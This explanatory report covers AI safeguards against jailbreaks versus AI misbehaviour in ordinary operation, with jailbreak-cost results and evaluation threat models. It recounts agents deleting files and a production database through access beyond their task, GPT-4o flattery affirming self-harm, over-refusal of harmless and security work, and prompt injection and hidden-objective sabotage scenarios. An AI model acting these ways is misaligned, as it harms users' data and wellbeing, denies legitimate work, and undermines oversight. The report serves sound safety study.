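# Keeping AI systems from misbehaving in ordinary operation when determined users can break their safeguards

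## Deliberate attacks and ordinary operation: the basic concepts

AI safety is the study of how to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence. Much of the work goes into safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. A developer may train a model to refuse certain requests, or run its answers through a filter before anyone sees them. Many researchers accept that a person with enough time, skill or money can eventually get past such measures, so they also ask how a system behaves when nobody is trying to break it. The sections below cover how researchers frame that question and what evidence they have, but not control protocols, which are detailed procedures for supervising a system that may be working against its overseers.

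### One assistant, two failures

Consider a coding assistant, a program that writes and edits software on request. A user asks it for malware, software designed to damage or break into other people's computers. The assistant refuses, but the user keeps trying and eventually gets the code. Later, a different user asks the assistant to tidy up a project, and it deletes files that nobody asked it to touch.

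Both failures have real counterparts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, observe that systems able to write working code also help people create malware, and that users can still sometimes get harmful output despite developers' precautions. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code, a coding assistant made by Anthropic, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the deletions to junctions, a feature of the Windows operating system. A junction looks like a folder but points to another folder elsewhere, so a program that deletes carelessly through one can wipe out the other folder's contents. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a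 smaller accident in November 2026. William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude, Anthropic's AI, to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He could recover the files through Dropbox, an online storage service.

The malware case is an example of misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. The input that finally worked is called a jailbreak because it got the model to do what its safeguards should have prevented. The person who found it is a determined user, someone who keeps trying to break a system's safeguards and has time, skill or money to put into it. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, so the user doesn't have to start over for each one.

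The deletions happened in ordinary operation, meaning use where nobody is trying to make the system misbehave. They are examples of misalignment in the broad sense of behaviour that nobody asked for and that departs from what the developer or user intended.

Ordinary operation can go wrong in plain conversation too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes an example from April 2025. OpenAI's tests reportedly missed how much its model GPT-4o had begun to flatter people, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. None of those users was attacking the model. The case is harder to classify when a fraudster hijacks an agent with instructions hidden in a document or web page. The user is innocent, but somebody is trying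 to make the system misbehave, so this report does not count it as ordinary operation.

### How much "misalignment" should cover

Some researchers would not call the lost files misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from very capable AI, uses the word only when a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It classes harm that a system causes without realising it as a mistake. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. By that standard, the loss of the 48,000 files was probably a mistake.

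The practical reason for drawing the line there is that mistakes have no adversary behind them. Shah and colleagues therefore expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, staged release and verifying actions before the system takes them, to deal with most mistakes. They think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, and leave them out of their plan.

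The word "knowingly" is the weak point in Shah and colleagues' definition. They say the definition relies on a very expansive notion of knowledge, which includes even a learned "instinctive" bias. Someone investigating an incident can see a deletion command in a log but has to guess why the system issued it. The Singapore Consensus describes the same difficulty in research. Scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so current alignment research in practice deals only with behaviour.

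The broad definition follows that practice and leaves open what the system knew. Its drawback is that a clumsy deletion and a calculated one get the same label, so readers can't infer hostile intent from a count of misaligned acts without examining the acts.

Whether an AI system counts as misaligned also depends on whose intentions are used as the standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people use "misalignment" relative to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. For example, an assistant that refuses to write malware goes against its user's intentions but does what its developer wants. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment relative to the developer's intent. This works for the malware example but is less helpful for Baude's lecture notes, where the relevant intention was Baude's.

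### Models, systems and agents

Safety researchers distinguish between an AI model and an AI system, a distinction lost in statements like "The AI deleted my files." The glossary of the Singapore Consensus defines an AI model as a computer program, often created automatically by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, into an application that people can use.

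Safeguards can be part of the model, like trained refusal, or part of the system around it, like an output filter. Trained refusal stays with the model wherever it is run, but an output filter is lost if someone runs the model without it. Models with publicly downloadable weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are a separate problem partly because whoever downloads one decides what to build around it.

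The division matters at least as much for ordinary operation. A model in a chat window can recommend a disastrous deletion, but somebody still has to type the command. If the same model has access to a file system, it can carry out the deletion itself. It is then part of an agent, which the Singapore Consensus defines as an AI that can make plans, adaptively perform tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, with little to no human oversight. Test results can depend heavily on the model's set-up, so a good result in one set-up is weak evidence about the same model in another.

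### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A system's capabilities are the tasks it can perform and how well it performs them. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes propensities as what a system tends to do. In the following sections, a propensity is how often a model does something when it is free to do otherwise.

The two kinds of failure depend on these properties differently. A determined user supplies the intention to do harm, so the damage is limited by the model's capability and whatever safeguards still hold. In ordinary operation, nobody supplies that intention. Any agent with permission to delete files can delete 48,000 of them, so its owner needs to know how often it will do so unasked.

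Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They begin with a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of succeeding at a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the logistic function, which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so the researchers give each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂ and multiply two such curves:

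P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency. The probability of success is high when θ lies between the limits and falls on either side, and A scales its peak to 1. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve approaches 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless chooser goes for the $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10, and both do worse on average than someone who goes for the $30. The same applies to deleting files. An agent that is too reluctant to delete anything cannot clean up a project, and one that is too willing also deletes the lecture notes.

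The researchers tried this on six families of language models, which they had pushed towards one extreme or the other. Propensities they estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back, and capabilities and propensities together predicted results better than either did alone. This is decent evidence that the distinction between capability and propensity is real. But the tendencies they measured are very different from the behaviour at issue here. The study covered four, including a preference for red over blue, and used easy questions so that lack of ability would not affect the results. An unprompted deletion in the middle of a long job is rarer and much harder to stage.

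Romero and colleagues have since extended the approach to 28 tendencies, and their quality check suggests the tests are still at an early stage. For each test question, a language model judged which range of a tendency the question called for, without seeing the range the question's writers intended. Its answer matched both ends of the intended range exactly in 30.5% of cases and was within one step at both ends in 83.2%. The Singapore Consensus likewise describes the science of evaluating capabilities and propensities as not fully mature.

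### Alignment, and two senses of control

The Singapore Consensus glossary defines alignment as creating or modifying an AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, with the emphasis currently on behaviour. It defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop, so that it behaves as desired. To stop the coding assistant from deleting files unasked, a developer working on alignment would change its training, while one working on control would add a check that halts any mass deletion and asks the user first.

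This broad sense of control comes from engineering. A thermostat controls a room's temperature, whatever the weather, by measuring it and switching the heating on or off. Control in this sense does not assume that the thing being controlled has goals of its own.

Writers on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far cleverer than any human, asked whether people could confine such a machine to an isolated computer, with tight limits on what went in and out. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He argued that a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later give them helpful advice that incidentally set it free. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, recommended "capability control" only as a supplement to giving the machine the right goals. A sealed-off machine would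 also be of little use.

The current narrow sense of "AI control" still assumes that the system may be untrustworthy, but mostly drops the idea of sealing it off. Shah and colleagues describe AI control as limiting the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned. They borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, like a bank employee who needs access to the accounts but might be dishonest. The organisation lets the insider work, but limits what it can reach and monitors what it does. The Singapore Consensus makes the same division within its chapter on control, separating conventional monitoring from methods for highly capable systems that may try to undermine the monitoring.

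A check on mass deletions is control in the broad sense, and it works the same way whether the agent is deleting files because it misread a junction or for some worse reason. To be control in the narrow sense, the check must also hold up against an agent that is trying to get around it, which is much harder to establish. Below, "control" has the broad meaning unless otherwise noted.

### If safeguards can be broken

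The central idea of this field is that if developers cannot make safeguards unbreakable, safety also depends on how a system behaves when nobody is attacking it. There is good evidence that developers cannot make the safeguards of current systems unbreakable. The Singapore Consensus calls frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, "persistently vulnerable" to jailbreaks, though it grants that developers' efforts to counter jailbreaks are useful. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers now combine several safeguards so that one failure does less damage.

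Ordinary operation would matter even if safeguards were perfect. An assistant that no one could trick into writing malware might still have deleted Baude's notes. But whether safeguards can be broken does affect what a developer can honestly promise. If they were unbreakable, a developer could promise that the system will never help with certain things, whoever asks. Since determined users can break them, the promise has to be about particular conditions, namely how much effort an attack takes and how often things go wrong in ordinary use.

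Progress on ordinary behaviour does not make up for weak safeguards, either, and may put more strain on them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI that reliably serves human goals can also serve a malicious person's goals. They are concerned with future AI of general, human-like ability, and they hold that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. A modest version of the point already applies to the coding assistant. As it gets better at finishing whatever job a user gives it without breaking things, it also becomes more useful to a user who wants malware.

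## How evaluations are framed: who is assumed to be hostile

Before researchers can evaluate a system's safety, they have to decide who, if anyone, to assume is trying to cause harm, because that decision determines both the test and the standard for passing it. For example, researchers who test a coding assistant with requests for malware learn nothing about how often it deletes files without being asked.

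### The parts of an evaluation

Evaluators have to decide who the adversary is, what resources it has, what setting the system will run in, what counts as failure and how much failure they will accept. The adversary and its resources are the core of the threat model, which describes who or what might cause harm, how, and with what resources.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) by where the pressure to misbehave comes from. In 13 it comes from the agent's surroundings, such as a web page with planted instructions. In nine it comes from interaction between agents, in eight from the task itself (for example, a performance target that is easiest to reach by breaking a rule), and in six from the agent's own tendencies. Only four involve a user who asks for something harmful.

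The researchers then ran 12 models through four of the benchmarks and found no sign that the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). The sample is small, and there was little reason to expect a test of refusing harmful requests to rank models in the same order as a test of resisting planted instructions. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is "safer" than another when they don't specify the adversary.

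Test results also depend on the setting. In *ActBench* (2026), a benchmark for office-assistant agents, attack success rates ranged from 10.1% to 94.4% across models running on the same surrounding software, and from 73.7% to 94.4% when the same model ran on different software. Most published tests are fairly artificial. Li and colleagues count 34 benchmarks that run agents in sandboxes, often with made-up tools, and only five that use real tools in isolated containers or put agents on live systems. They also report that more realistic benchmarks find more unsafe behaviour than simpler ones do for similar risks, so a good score in a simple sandbox may overstate the agent's safety.

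"Failure" can mean that the agent issued a forbidden command, that harm resulted, or that a bad pattern showed up over many scenarios. An agent that deletes a database that has a good backup has failed in the first sense but may have done little harm.

Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on them. ST-WebAgentBench, a set of 375 web tasks that Li and colleagues describe, avoids this by counting a task as complete only if the agent both finishes it and follows the stated policies. On average, agents followed the policies in fewer than two-thirds of the tasks they finished.

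Because all these choices affect the result, the Singapore Consensus asks evaluators to document them, including the system version, the environment, the task, the success criteria, and the assumptions that connect their observations to a real-world risk. Evaluators often leave these assumptions unstated, but readers need them to know what a score is evidence for.

### One deleted database, four assumptions

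In April 2026 PocketOS, an American company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live production database. According to its founder, Jeremy Crane, whose account Information Age reported, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. After hitting a mismatch in its login credentials, the agent found an unrelated connection to the company's cloud provider, Railway, that allowed deletions, and used it to delete a storage volume.

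The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held both the live data and the latest backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Railway later recovered the recent data.

Nobody was attacking PocketOS, but someone checking in advance whether an agent might destroy a production database could have made any of four assumptions about the source of the danger.

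A hostile user might be a contractor with a grudge who asks the agent to wipe the database. Such a user has an account, some time and perhaps a collection of jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a procedure for evaluating safeguards against users like this. Developers first turn a usage rule, such as "users are not allowed to launch cyberattacks", into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from being able to launch them. They name the people they are guarding against and state their assumptions. They then list the safeguards, gather evidence on how well they work, plan regular reassessments because new jailbreaks keep appearing, and decide whether all of this is enough.

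For the database, the requirement would be that only people with the authority to delete data can get the agent to do so. It has to mention authority because administrators often delete databases for good reasons. Since a determined user will probably succeed eventually, a realistic standard is that the agent withstands a stated amount of expert effort. Hostile users don't always need to be determined. Li and colleagues cite results from the AgentHarm benchmark in which GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 48–55% of harmful tasks without any jailbreak.

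The danger might instead come from a third party. For example, an attacker files a support ticket containing an instruction for any AI agent reading it to delete the database, and an innocent employee asks an agent to summarise the day's tickets. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker controls a piece of text but usually can't see the agent's replies or argue with the agent.

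AgentDojo, a widely used test of this kind, has 97 realistic user tasks and 629 security cases. As *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) describes it, the agent works on a legitimate request, and one of its tools returns relevant information with malicious instructions mixed in. Evaluators record whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished the user's task, because an attack can disrupt the task without achieving its own aim. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o's task completion rate fell from 69% to 50% under attack. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, recommends that security claims also state the agent's permissions and the exact trust boundary, which here means which sources' instructions the agent should follow and which sources it should treat only as information.

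A careless but well-meaning model can cause harm without an attacker. Calling it well-meaning assumes that its errors serve no goal. They may be frequent and serious, but the model doesn't save them for moments when nobody is checking. ToolEmu, an early test built on this assumption, includes requests that leave out necessary details. In an example from *ASTRA* (2025), a user asks an agent to "check the balance" and the agent transfers money.

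To test for a PocketOS-style accident, evaluators would give the agent many ordinary tasks, add obstacles such as a failed login, and look for changes that nobody requested. *ActBench* offers a usable criterion for failure. An agent fails if its actions go beyond the permissions and changes that a harmless task requires. The PocketOS agent failed by that criterion as soon as it used the unrelated connection, regardless of what it did next. To pass, an agent would have to keep its failure rate below a set limit, such as one unrequested deletion in so many thousand tasks.

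Existing tests miss at least one cause of this kind of failure. When an agent's working memory fills up, the software around it summarises what came before, and the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues say that real incidents have happened this way, yet none of the 40 benchmarks covers it.

Finally, evaluators might assume that the model could be working against its overseers. Such a model might delete the database to destroy a record of its earlier actions, choosing a moment when nobody was watching and making the deletion look like routine maintenance. It can use its permissions, its knowledge of the monitoring, and however many attempts it gets before somebody notices. Evaluators then test whether the permissions, monitoring and backups would still prevent or undo the damage. SHADE-Arena, another benchmark in the survey, gives agents a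 hidden harmful objective to pursue while appearing harmless. Because the evaluators supply the objective, the results measure how well the checks work and how capable the model is of evading them, but not how often it would try unprompted.

The table compares the four versions. Evaluators must fill in the stated amounts and rates themselves, based on how much a lost database would cost.

| Assumed source of harm | Its resources | Test | Passing mark |
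|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile user | An account, time, skill, jailbreaks | Skilled testers without authority to delete data try to make the agent delete it | No deletion within a stated amount of expert effort; authorised deletions still work |
| Third party | Text in a ticket, file or web page that the agent reads | The agent gets an ordinary task, and planted text tells it to delete the database | Attacks succeed no more than a stated share of the time; the agent still finishes its task |
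| Careless model | None, since nobody is hostile | The agent gets many ordinary tasks, some with obstacles such as a failed login | Unrequested deletions stay below a stated rate per task |
| Model working against its overseers | Its permissions and its knowledge of the monitoring | Testers have the model try to delete the database unnoticed | Checks block the deletion, or backups undo it, even when the model tries as hard as it can |

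A safeguard that works in one row may be useless in another. Crane complained that Railway's system had no confirmation step. Asking the user to confirm would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and it would help against planted text. It would not stop the contractor with a grudge, who would simply confirm. It would help against a model working to avoid oversight only if every route to the data required confirmation.

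The incident doesn't show which assumption was right. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent's reply included "I guessed instead of verifying", which fits carelessness. But the model generated that reply after the command had run, so it is weak evidence of why the command ran. A model concealing its intent could have produced the same sentence.

### Determined users and untrusted models

Researchers who study jailbreaks and researchers who study AI control both talk about adversaries, red teams and worst cases, but they have different adversaries in mind. In work on misuse, the adversary is a determined user. In control evaluations, narrowly defined, the possible adversary is the model, and the user may be one of the people the evaluation is meant to protect.

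A successful jailbreak doesn't show that a model has aims of its own. If anything, it shows that the model was too obedient to the user. Conversely, monitoring that would catch a model acting against its overseers may offer no protection when the overseer is the one who wants the data deleted.

*Risky-Bench* (2026) makes a related distinction in different terms. It uses "security" only for resistance to deliberate attackers, such as someone who plants instructions in a tool's output, and "agent safety" for both attacks and accidents. Under that usage, a report that an agent is "safe" could refer to any row of the table, so readers need to check the threat model.

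### Worst-case and average-case claims

Let p(x) be the probability that an agent fails on input x. An average-case claim is about the mean of p(x) over the inputs real users send. A worst-case claim is about the largest value of p(x) over all the inputs the assumed adversary could send.

Agent A might delete the database whenever a message contains one particular string of characters, and never otherwise. The string turns up by chance in one ordinary task in ten million. Agent B might delete the database in one task in 10,000, whatever the input. In the worst case, A is certain to fail and B still fails only one time in 10,000, so an attacker who knew the string would much rather face A. On average, though, B fails a thousand times as often as A, so a company worried only about accidents should choose A.

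A low average failure rate doesn't limit the worst case, because the inputs that cause failure may be rare in ordinary use but easy for an attacker to send. We also can't infer much about the average from a terrible worst case. But the average can't exceed the maximum, so a proof that no input makes the agent fail more than once in a million tries would limit the average to that rate too.

Testers can't currently provide such a proof. The Singapore Consensus points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and that established methods can't estimate the true worst case with high confidence. In practice, evaluators therefore need separate evidence for each kind of claim.

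Scale complicates both claims. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses "worst-query risk", the highest probability of drawing out a given behaviour across n queries in real use. More queries can only raise that maximum, so a product with ten million users may have a higher worst-query risk than it had in a trial with a thousand. A model can also give different answers to the same input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that a seemingly safe model can produce harmful outputs that are rare for a given input but would still occur at deployment scale. Testing each input once is therefore not enough, even for a worst-case claim.

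Evaluators usually use tests with a hostile user or a planted instruction to make worst-case claims, limited to a stated amount of effort. They use tests for carelessness to estimate average behavior. A control evaluation combines both approaches, since evaluators assume the worst about the model's intentions but usually want to know what it could do during normal work.

### Whether to assume the worst

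The main reason to assume that a model may be hostile is that its good behaviour in tests may not last. Models can sometimes recognise a test, and a model that was concealing its aims would behave well until misbehaving served those aims. If it could reliably tell tests from real work, no number of passed tests would distinguish it from a trustworthy model. If a system stays safe even when the model tries to do harm, its owner doesn't have to determine the model's aims, which nobody can yet do reliably.

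Assuming that an agent is hostile can also prevent accidents. Had someone at PocketOS asked what a hostile agent could do from the staging environment, they might have found a connection with the authority to delete production data, no confirmation step, and backups in the same volume as the data. Crane said he hadn't known the backups were stored there, although Railway's documentation mentioned it. When critics suggested that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". A worst-case review should look for access that an agent could find this way, and the reviewer wouldn't need to know how often Claude Opus 4.6 makes mistakes.

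However, supervision takes a lot of work. Information Age reported that in a Rubrik survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, roughly 86% said agents took more effort to oversee manually than they saved. Rubrik sells AI security products and so has an interest in that answer, but the complaint is plausible, since an agent that has to stop for approval at every change may not be worth using.

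Caution can also make the agent worse at its job. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that a defence may reduce successful attacks by refusing many harmless actions. Li and colleagues describe IS-Bench, a test of simulated household robots in which getting the models to reason about safety made them safer but less able to complete tasks.

Worst-case tests also don't measure how often a model attempts something harmful in ordinary use, which is the number most customers want. If a control evaluation finds that the checks would stop 95% of attempted deletions, a company still doesn't know whether to expect an attempt every week or never. If a developer halves the rate of unprompted deletions, an evaluation that assumes hostility from the start won't show the improvement.

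The weight each side deserves depends on what the agent can break and whether anyone can repair it. Assuming the worst makes sense for an agent with access to a production database, because keeping backups elsewhere and denying the agent permission to delete are small inconveniences compared with a 30-hour outage. The failure rate is a better guide for an agent that renumbers pages in a document with a good version history.

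### Does better alignment make misuse easier?

The four assumptions have so far led to separate tests, but the underlying risks are connected if Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right that alignment techniques can make misuse more likely.

Their argument begins with a dilemma about AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive work. If such a system is misaligned, it may take power for itself. If it is aligned, it will pursue the goals of some person or group (the "alignment target") that may want to dominate everyone else. They don't think the dilemma holds by definition, because a target that included everyone whose interests matter morally would leave nobody for the system to disregard. They therefore treat the tradeoff between these risks as a question about the methods developers actually use.

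One alignment method is learning from feedback, in which people or other AI systems compare a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Developers usually want the result to be helpful, honest and harmless. Another is representation engineering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity to make it, for instance, more honest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that these methods could enable misuse in two ways. Users who get past the harmlessness training get a more helpful and truthful assistant. Designers, or anyone else able to retrain the model, can also use the same methods to give it malicious goals. They argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because the system wouldn't reliably carry out anyone's plan.

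The argument's weak point is its comparison with no alignment at all. Nobody would buy an agent that ignores instructions, so developers are usually deciding whether to make a usable agent behave somewhat better. The effect on misuse then depends on what the training changes. Teaching the database agent to follow long instructions more accurately would help the contractor with a grudge. Teaching it never to use a connection unrelated to its task would have stopped the PocketOS deletion and might also get in the contractor's way. Teaching it to ask before deleting anything would make little difference to him.

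Harmlessness training complicates the argument further, since it is part of the same package. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that it works against misuse, but reply that a model without training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous in the first place. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us whether the whole package raises or lowers misuse. That depends on how often refusals hold and how much extra help a malicious user gets when they fail. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung measure neither. They call the matter "necessarily speculative" and note that they looked at only a few techniques.

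Tests of web agents provide some indirect support. In WASP, a benchmark for planted instructions, attackers made at least partial progress in up to 86% of cases. According to Li and colleagues, the WASP paper describes the current state as largely "security by incompetence", meaning that agents often aren't capable enough to complete the attacker's task. Better agents will lose that protection. But this is evidence about capability more than alignment, and the attackers in WASP are third parties. A direct test would be to train the same base model in several ways and measure how much each version helps malicious users and how often it does damage unasked.

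Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung identify some work that may avoid the tradeoff. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile, and they see no comparably direct way for it to lead to misuse. They also favour measures outside the model, such as independent risk assessments and clearer liability for harm, which could reduce both risks. Smaller fixes can avoid the tradeoff too. Railway said that changes to its API, the interface the agent used to send its command, would prevent a repeat of the PocketOS deletion, and those changes don't make the agent more useful to someone who wants to delete the data.

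## Tests of safeguards against determined users

Nobody has proved that every safeguard must fail. The claim that a determined user eventually gets through is based mostly on experience, because skilled testers keep breaking safeguards. The strength of that evidence depends on who the testers were, how much they could spend and what they counted as success.

### The UK institute's results

Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests safeguards in partnership with leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of work. By then the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they had attacked.

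A jailbreak can make a model less competent and leave the attacker with bad advice, but the jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI discussed an older study that found accuracy losses of up to 92%. Newer work found almost no loss in recent frontier models, and he advised against relying on such losses for safety.

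The institute also compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests for help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same with the second. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well.

The fortyfold improvement was measured on two systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of request, so it isn't a rate of progress for the whole field. The tasks also differed. On the first system the expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new jailbreak. If somebody published that jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes too, unless the developer had fixed the weakness by then.

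UK AISI found much less improvement outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that breaking safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

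The institute has continued to find jailbreaks in newer models. According to the American think tank CNAS (2026), it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the institute needed hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer work by agents.

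Comparing the six hours in 2026 with the seven in 2025 is a poor way to judge whether safeguards improved. The GPT-5.5 test covered cyber misuse, which developers find harder to block than biological misuse, and CNAS writes that jailbreaks had become easier to find by then. Attackers also improve, so safeguards may have become much stronger even if breaking them takes about as long.

### What "held" means on FAR.AI's leaderboard

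AISI's figures come from experts working on one system at a time. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) instead ran the same 1,500 attacks against flagship models from four companies. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from mostly public methods, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

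| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 is a statistical estimate of the least an attacker would have to spend, not the amount FAR.AI spent before giving up. If 1,000 attacks drawn at random from a large pool all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 of the pool would work. An attacker drawing from the same pool should therefore expect to try more than 300 attacks before one works. Multiplying the number of attacks by the cost of testing each one gives the minimum, which Timm and colleagues estimate at $14,200 for each domain.

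So "held" means that this collection of attacks included no universal jailbreak, and that an attacker searching the same way would probably have to spend more than $14,200 to find one. That figure covers queries to the model but not wages, and it assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

The estimated cost of breaking a model's safeguards depends on the method of calculation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, gives $24 for Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards. The technical report's more elaborate estimate is $206, for an attacker who needs one reusable jailbreak and pays to confirm that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues got the same ranking of models each time they varied their assumptions, so the ranking deserves more trust than any single dollar figure.

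FAR.AI also deliberately limited the test. It left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which cost more to run but can work better against strong defences, and it tested only chat responses, not agents. The automatic graders were strict, and a human check of 600 sampled responses found that they had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 80% of requests would score only a little over 60% and wouldn't count as universal. These misses hardly affect the comparison between 385 jailbreaks and none, but they make a finding of no jailbreaks less reassuring.

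Other testers have broken the models that withstood FAR.AI's tests. AISI jailbroke Fable 5, for example. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's article on OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch. OpenAI says that before release it dealt with the specific attacks reported to it, so the version FAR.AI tested may have been stronger. Even so, Gleave, whose organisation runs the leaderboard, said his team takes on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak for models like these. That is far more effort than a random search, but a determined expert could do it.

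The weaker models' results varied by domain. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gleave attributes this partly to developers having worked on biology first, since safeguards need about a year of refinement before they are reasonably robust. If he is right, the low prices in other domains reflect developers' priorities more than what is technically possible.

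### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refused everything would do well on the AISI and FAR.AI tests, as it would on many agent benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tries to avoid this in its Safety Index. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. Both sets of requests cover the same types of harm, so a model can't do well just by avoiding a whole subject. Refusing harmful requests counts for more because the first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

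Buyers need to see how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, as well as the combined score, because models that behave differently can get the same total. Suppose refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones would score about 87, and so would one that refuses 85% and answers 90%. A public chatbot's owner might prefer the first, while a hospital laboratory whose staff ask legitimate questions about pathogens all day might well choose the second.

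The index is also a fairly easy test of safeguards against determined users. Four of its five parts are public evaluations, and the fifth checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. Artificial Analysis plans to add harder attacks in later versions.

Developers of the strongest models have accepted a good deal of over-refusal. CNAS notes that Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguards cautious, knowing they would sometimes block harmless requests. When Gleave asked the model how sake ferments, it classified the question as biology and switched him to a less capable model. Over-refusal is a more serious problem in security work. Anthropic says it expects Fable 5 to block activities such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points, until the company has better ways to identify legitimate users.

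AI companies can keep a wide margin in biology because few customers need the answers that fall inside it. This is much harder for cyber misuse. Gleave points out that harmful and legitimate programming can look very similar, and AI companies earn much of their money from coding. He also said that after an OpenAI test agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had to analyse the incident with an open-weight model because closed models refused to help.

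### Measuring robustness in hours and dollars

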